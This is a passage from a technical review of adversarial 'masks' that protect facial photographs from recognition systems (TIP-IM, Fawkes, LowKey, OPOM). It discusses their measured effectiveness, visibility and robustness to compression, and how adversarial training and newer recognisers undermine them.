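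Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested identification in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*, using 500 people from a collection of celebrity portraits and a gallery that also held four targets. On average, a target ranked first in 13.8% of searches and in the top five in 41.8%. Having fewer targets may explain some of the gap from the original 33%, because Yang and colleagues found that success rises with the number of targets before levelling off.

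### Whether the masked photographs look the same

The goal stated in the 2021 abstract is for protected photographs to remain "visually identical" to the originals for human viewers. The measurements in the first version don't show that TIP-IM achieved this. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images by local brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 1 for identical images. Without the naturalness penalty, the masked photographs scored about 0.65. With γ at 0.6, the highest setting in the table, they scored between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on the surrogate.

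The same table also gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, another way of expressing MSE. Without the penalty it was about 25.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 14 levels per pixel value. That is impossible under a limit of 12, so either this test allowed larger changes or Yang and colleagues computed the ratio differently. Even 12 levels is far more than the 1.8 that the 2019 attack needed on ArcFace after 10,000 queries. A mask needs larger changes because it has to work on models its maker has never seen, whereas an attacker who can query the system can stop just past its decision boundary.

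Raising γ makes the photograph look better but eventually weakens the protection. Targeted success rose slightly at first, then fell, and in the paper's example pictures the more natural versions tended to fail. The penalty also barely changed the MMD itself, which fell by less than 1% as γ went from 0 to 0.6 (from about 0.757 to 0.752 for ArcFace), while SSIM rose from 0.65 to 0.78.

Other researchers disagree about how visible the masks are. Wang and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.74 and describe "noticeable noise", and in *DiffProtect* (2023), Liu, Lau and colleagues contrast their own images with TIP-IM's obvious noise pattern. Both groups were promoting rival methods. *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services* (2025), which compared TIP-IM with two other methods, concludes that TIP-IM balances protection and image quality.

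*Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (Salar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher SSIM of 0.92. Part of the difference may come from how much of each picture the face fills. The mask covers only the face, so a picture with more background would score higher even if the face looked just as noisy.

### The test on Tencent's face search

Yang and colleagues also tried the masks on a commercial face-search service from Tencent's AI Open Platform, which had supplied the verification service for the 2019 test. They searched their gallery of about 1,000 people with 20 probes. The service ranked the right person first for all 20 unmasked probes. Once the probes were masked, it ranked one of the ten targets first for 6 and in the top five for 16.

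Yang and colleagues do not say whether the owner or a bystander came first for the other 14 probes. They report only that the owners' pictures received lower similarity scores than before, by varying amounts, so anywhere from 6 to 20 owners could have lost first place. The targeted result is also imprecise because there were so few probes. With 6 successes out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

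## Whether masks still work when recognition systems improve

A company that hardens its recogniser against impostors may also expose people who rely on masks to stay hidden.

### What hardening does

In *RobFR*, the benchmark Dong co-wrote, Yang and colleagues tested 15 ordinary models, nine models with defences, and commercial services from Microsoft and Tencent. On the open models they ran a white-box gradient attack and searched for the smallest limit per pixel value at which it succeeded. These are the median limits for one ordinary model and four of the defences, in levels out of 255:

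| Model or defence | To dodge | To impersonate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no defence | 1.59 | 1.05 | 99.7% |
| JPEG compression of each input | 2.77 | 2.23 | 99.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 4.56 | 4.77 | 99.4% |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 10.34 | 10.23 | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 10.59 | 10.30 | 91.0% |

For dodging, all 15 ordinary models had medians between 1.06 and 1.78 levels. Thirteen of the models were more than 99% accurate, and the other two were more than 98% accurate.

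Adversarial training, the strongest defence, trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. It looks for the weights w that minimise

average over photographs of max L(f(x + η), y)

where x is a photograph, y is the person it shows, η is a change of at most 8 levels per value, and L measures the model's error. For each photograph, an attack first takes nine steps of one level to find a harmful η. The training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. It made dodging and impersonation about equally hard, so a company that used it against impostors would also weaken masks.

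Adversarial training makes face recognition much less accurate. On the standard LFW test of 6,000 pairs, 91.3% accuracy means about 520 mistakes, compared with about 18 for ResNet50. Versions designed for faces did worse, with accuracies from 85.0% to 88.9%. A payment company is unlikely to accept that many errors.

TIP-IM allows changes of up to 12 levels. Against ResNet50, that is more than seven times what a white-box attacker typically needs, and the surplus helps the mask transfer. Against the hardened models, half the photographs would need more than about 10 levels even if the mask's maker had full access to the model. That leaves almost no surplus, so TIP-IM would probably fail much more often. Yang and colleagues did not test TIP-IM in *RobFR*, so this is an inference. They also measured verification, which is a stricter test for a mask than a gallery search.

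To test the commercial services, Yang and colleagues used four public models to make altered photographs. At each step they covered four small squares around facial features such as the eyes and nose, so that the changes would not depend too much on the areas one model relies on. Against Microsoft's service, 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts succeeded. Tencent's service was more resistant, but they still judged it unreliable for security-critical uses.

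### Masking the photographs a company stores

TIP-IM masks the probe and assumes that the gallery holds clear pictures of the owner. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) instead masked the photographs a recogniser learns from or stores, to stop it from recognising clear pictures of the person later, such as those from a street camera.

Fawkes moves each photograph's vector towards a very different person's while keeping the visible change below a limit. A company that collects the photographs then files misleading vectors under the user's name. Shan and colleagues report more than 95% protection in their experiments. They also achieved 100% protection against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ after supplying each with masked photographs of themselves.

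In practice, a company would probably collect both masked and clear photographs of the same person. Shan and colleagues concede that users cannot control every picture that friends, employers or government websites post. The invented gallery used earlier shows the effect. Suppose the company has filed two photographs under A's name, a clear one at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a masked one at (0, 0.28, 0.96), alongside B and C. Two new photographs of A have these cosines with the stored ones:

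| New photograph of A | Stored A, clear | Stored A, masked | Stored B | Stored C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, at (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Masked, at (0, 0.352, 0.936) | 0.21 | 0.997 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

TIP-IM is designed for the case where only A's clear photograph is on file, and the system would take the new masked one for B. Fawkes is designed for the reverse case, where only A's masked photograph is on file, and the system would take the new clear one for B. With both photographs on file, the system recognises A whether the new one is masked or clear.

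With real masks, the masked pictures may not end up so close together. TIP-IM can move different photographs of one person towards different targets, which would make a match between two masked pictures less likely. Its published tests used only unmasked gallery pictures of the owners, so they do not measure this risk.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, found that a single unmasked picture among a person's masked ones was enough to break the protection of Fawkes and similar tools. Shan and colleagues kept protection above 80% with half the photographs unmasked, but they needed a decoy identity whose pictures they had altered to resemble the user's in feature space. *FoggySight* (2020) also proposed that users protect one another. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that such cooperation cannot help people whose unmasked photographs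 are already online, because a company can build its gallery from pictures posted before masks existed.

They add that training on a mixture of clear and masked pictures can make the recogniser itself more robust. If a company trains a model on both kinds of picture labelled with the same person's name, the model learns to give them similar vectors, even if the company didn't intend it.

### A fixed photograph and a changing recogniser

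Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mainly object that a user must choose a mask before posting a picture and cannot change it once someone has saved a copy. The company can choose its recogniser years later, when it may know how the mask works. Faces change slowly enough for a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 to recognise the same person at 30, so the mask has to defeat every recogniser the company could use in that period. A better mask developed later protects only pictures posted afterwards.

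Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways to exploit this, using Fawkes, a similar tool called LowKey, and more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities.

A company that knows about the masking tools can run them on public photographs and train its model on the results. Before this training, a recogniser failed on 55% to 77% of clear pictures of people who had masked all their online photographs, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Afterwards, the masked users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. This training is easier than the adversarial training in *RobFR*, because the model only has to resist masks already in use, rather than whatever change would fool it most. A separate detector found masked pictures with 99.8% precision and recall.

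The company also doesn't have to accept lower accuracy. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran an accurate model first and used a robust one only when the accurate model was unsure, which happened with fewer than 2% of clear pictures. The combination was at least as accurate as the accurate model alone and still resisted the masks. The loss of accuracy in *RobFR* may therefore do little to deter companies from defending against known masks.

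A company can defeat masks without knowing anything about them by waiting for better recognition models. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the model used to compute its masks. An update in April 2021 worked perfectly against the newer model it targeted but failed against MagFace, a recogniser published the month before. Switching to the update did not help earlier users. When half of a user's pictures were masked with the first version and half with the update, the newer target model failed on only 6% of unmasked pictures.

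LowKey fooled MagFace but largely failed against a recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and captions. That recogniser's error rate was 16% for LowKey users, compared with 8% without masks.

A test with pictures of ordinary objects shows the decline over a longer period. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered the pictures by up to 16 levels to fool four models that were leading in 2015. The changes removed the correct label from those models' top five predictions every time. The correct label was in the top five for 36% of the pictures with a model from December 2015, and for 86% with one from October 2020.

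### What applies to TIP-IM

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues list TIP-IM among the tools against face recognition, but they did not test it. They note that users have the advantage when they alter their appearance at the moment of recognition, because they can adapt to the system in use. TIP-IM's users lose this advantage once a stranger saves a photograph they have posted, because the stranger can search with it again when a better model appears.

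TIP-IM's code is public, so a company could also train a model on its masks. The results for Fawkes and LowKey do not show how well that would work. Using a robust model only when the accurate one is unsure might work less well against TIP-IM, because it moves a photograph's features towards those of a particular person. If that person is in the gallery, the accurate model may return a confident wrong answer. Running both models on every search would avoid this problem.

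The objection about clear photographs applies mainly to Fawkes and LowKey. TIP-IM is designed for galleries that already contain clear pictures of the person it protects, so a company cannot defeat it just by collecting old ones. The harm from failure also differs. If Fawkes fails, a company can recognise the person in new pictures from any camera, whereas a failure of TIP-IM lets a stranger identify the person in the masked photographs.

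Supporters of these tools argue that imperfect protection is still worth having. When Fawkes was new, Ben Zhao, one of its creators, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that short-term countermeasures were possible but such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call for legislation instead. The counterargument, in an article from the department, is that companies will exploit loopholes in any regulation and that "tools like Fawkes fill that gap".

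Neither argument solves the problem of saved photographs. A mask may still defeat a search made soon after posting, which could be enough protection against a stalker using an ordinary app. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that some people will post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. If the masks later fail, they will be worse off than if they had never used masks.

### Masks that address particular weaknesses

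TIP-IM computes a new mask for every photograph. *OPOM* (Zhong and Deng, 2022) computes one mask per person, which that person can add to any later picture. It finds the mask by moving the person's photographs away from the part of feature space that the person normally occupies. Zhong and Deng also tried the method on videos from *Sherlock*.

*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) describes a way to make a personal mask from one photograph. Two of the method's components together raised the average success rate across six models from 76.6% to 86.6% for the first search result, and from 69.2% to 80.8% for the first five. Masks made using ArcFace kept working on other models after compression, blurring, added noise and changes in brightness or contrast.

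A reusable mask saves computation but may be easier to remove. Someone with the original and masked copies of one picture could estimate the pattern and subtract it from other pictures with the same mask. Shan and colleagues gave each photograph a different pattern partly to make the masks harder to detect and remove.

The 2023 paper on frequency-restricted attacks takes another approach, limiting the scale of detail that a mask can change. Tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues suggest that this limit matters. Software shrinks a photograph by sampling it at regularly spaced points. When the researchers shifted those points by half a pixel of the smaller image, the dodging success rate of masks that could use fine detail fell 31 percentage points from 60%. Masks limited to coarser patterns started at only 41% but lost less than one point. In a similar test on aligned faces, TIP-IM's success rate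 fell from 42.9% to 36.4%.

### Compression, cleaning and newer recognisers

Websites often compress pictures, and a stranger can try to remove the mask before running a face search. According to *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025), Fawkes and OPOM protected people less well after light JPEG compression (quality 90) or added noise.

Parlayıcı and colleagues tested much stronger compression, at quality 30, on two other kinds of mask. Dodging success fell from 55.9% to 28.7% for masks made with the 2018 momentum attack that TIP-IM draws on. It fell only from 93.2% to 92.0% for masks made with their own method, which concentrates the changes where they help most and allows changes of up to 26 levels in places. Compression can therefore weaken some masks much more than others. TIP-IM also uses momentum, so it may be vulnerable too, but this test did not include it.

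*Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* reports that smoothing with filters of up to 7 by 7 pixels weakened its mask only slightly. *AEGIS* (2025) tests its masks against 49 transformations, including denoising and AI face restoration, but on three-dimensional avatars instead of ordinary photographs. With its strong, uniform mask, recognition systems still verified the person in 0.44% of cases on average. With a less visible mask, which leaves less of the pattern to survive cleaning, the average was 4.83%, and a full sequence of cleaning steps raised it to 15.0%.

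*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* finds that older masks now protect people much less against commercial face recognition services than their original papers reported, and attributes the decline to updates to those services. The companies do not disclose their models, so differences between the tests could explain part of the decline.

Parlayıcı and colleagues compared masks on older and newer recognisers directly. They made the masks on older models, either on whole photographs alone or with a mixture of whole photographs and aligned faces. They then tested them on four older models, three newer ones, Face++ and Amazon's Rekognition, using about 100 photographs for each commercial service. These are the dodging success rates, with aligned faces for the open models:

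| Mask | Older models | Newer models | Face++ | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, whole photographs | 24.4% | 1.9% | 13.1% | 8% |
| Momentum, with aligned faces | 74.6% | 47.3% | 56.6% | 54% |
| Concentrated changes, whole photographs | 86.0% | 35.1% | 61.6% | 18% |
| Concentrated changes, with aligned faces | 98.2% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 74% |

All four masks did worse on the newer models, but how their makers prepared the faces mattered at least as much as the age of the recogniser. TIP-IM computes its masks on aligned faces, so the near-total failure in the first row is a poor guide to its performance. In a separate test, momentum masks made only on aligned faces succeeded in 89.7% of cases on one newer model and 75.3% on another. But those masks allowed larger changes than TIP-IM does, so TIP-IM's success rates would probably be lower.

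Adding a newer recogniser to the surrogates also helped. With the mixture of whole photographs and aligned faces, this addition raised the momentum masks' success on one unseen newer model from 60.3% to 86.0%. Owners can apply updated masks to new photographs, but copies that strangers have already saved keep the old masks.
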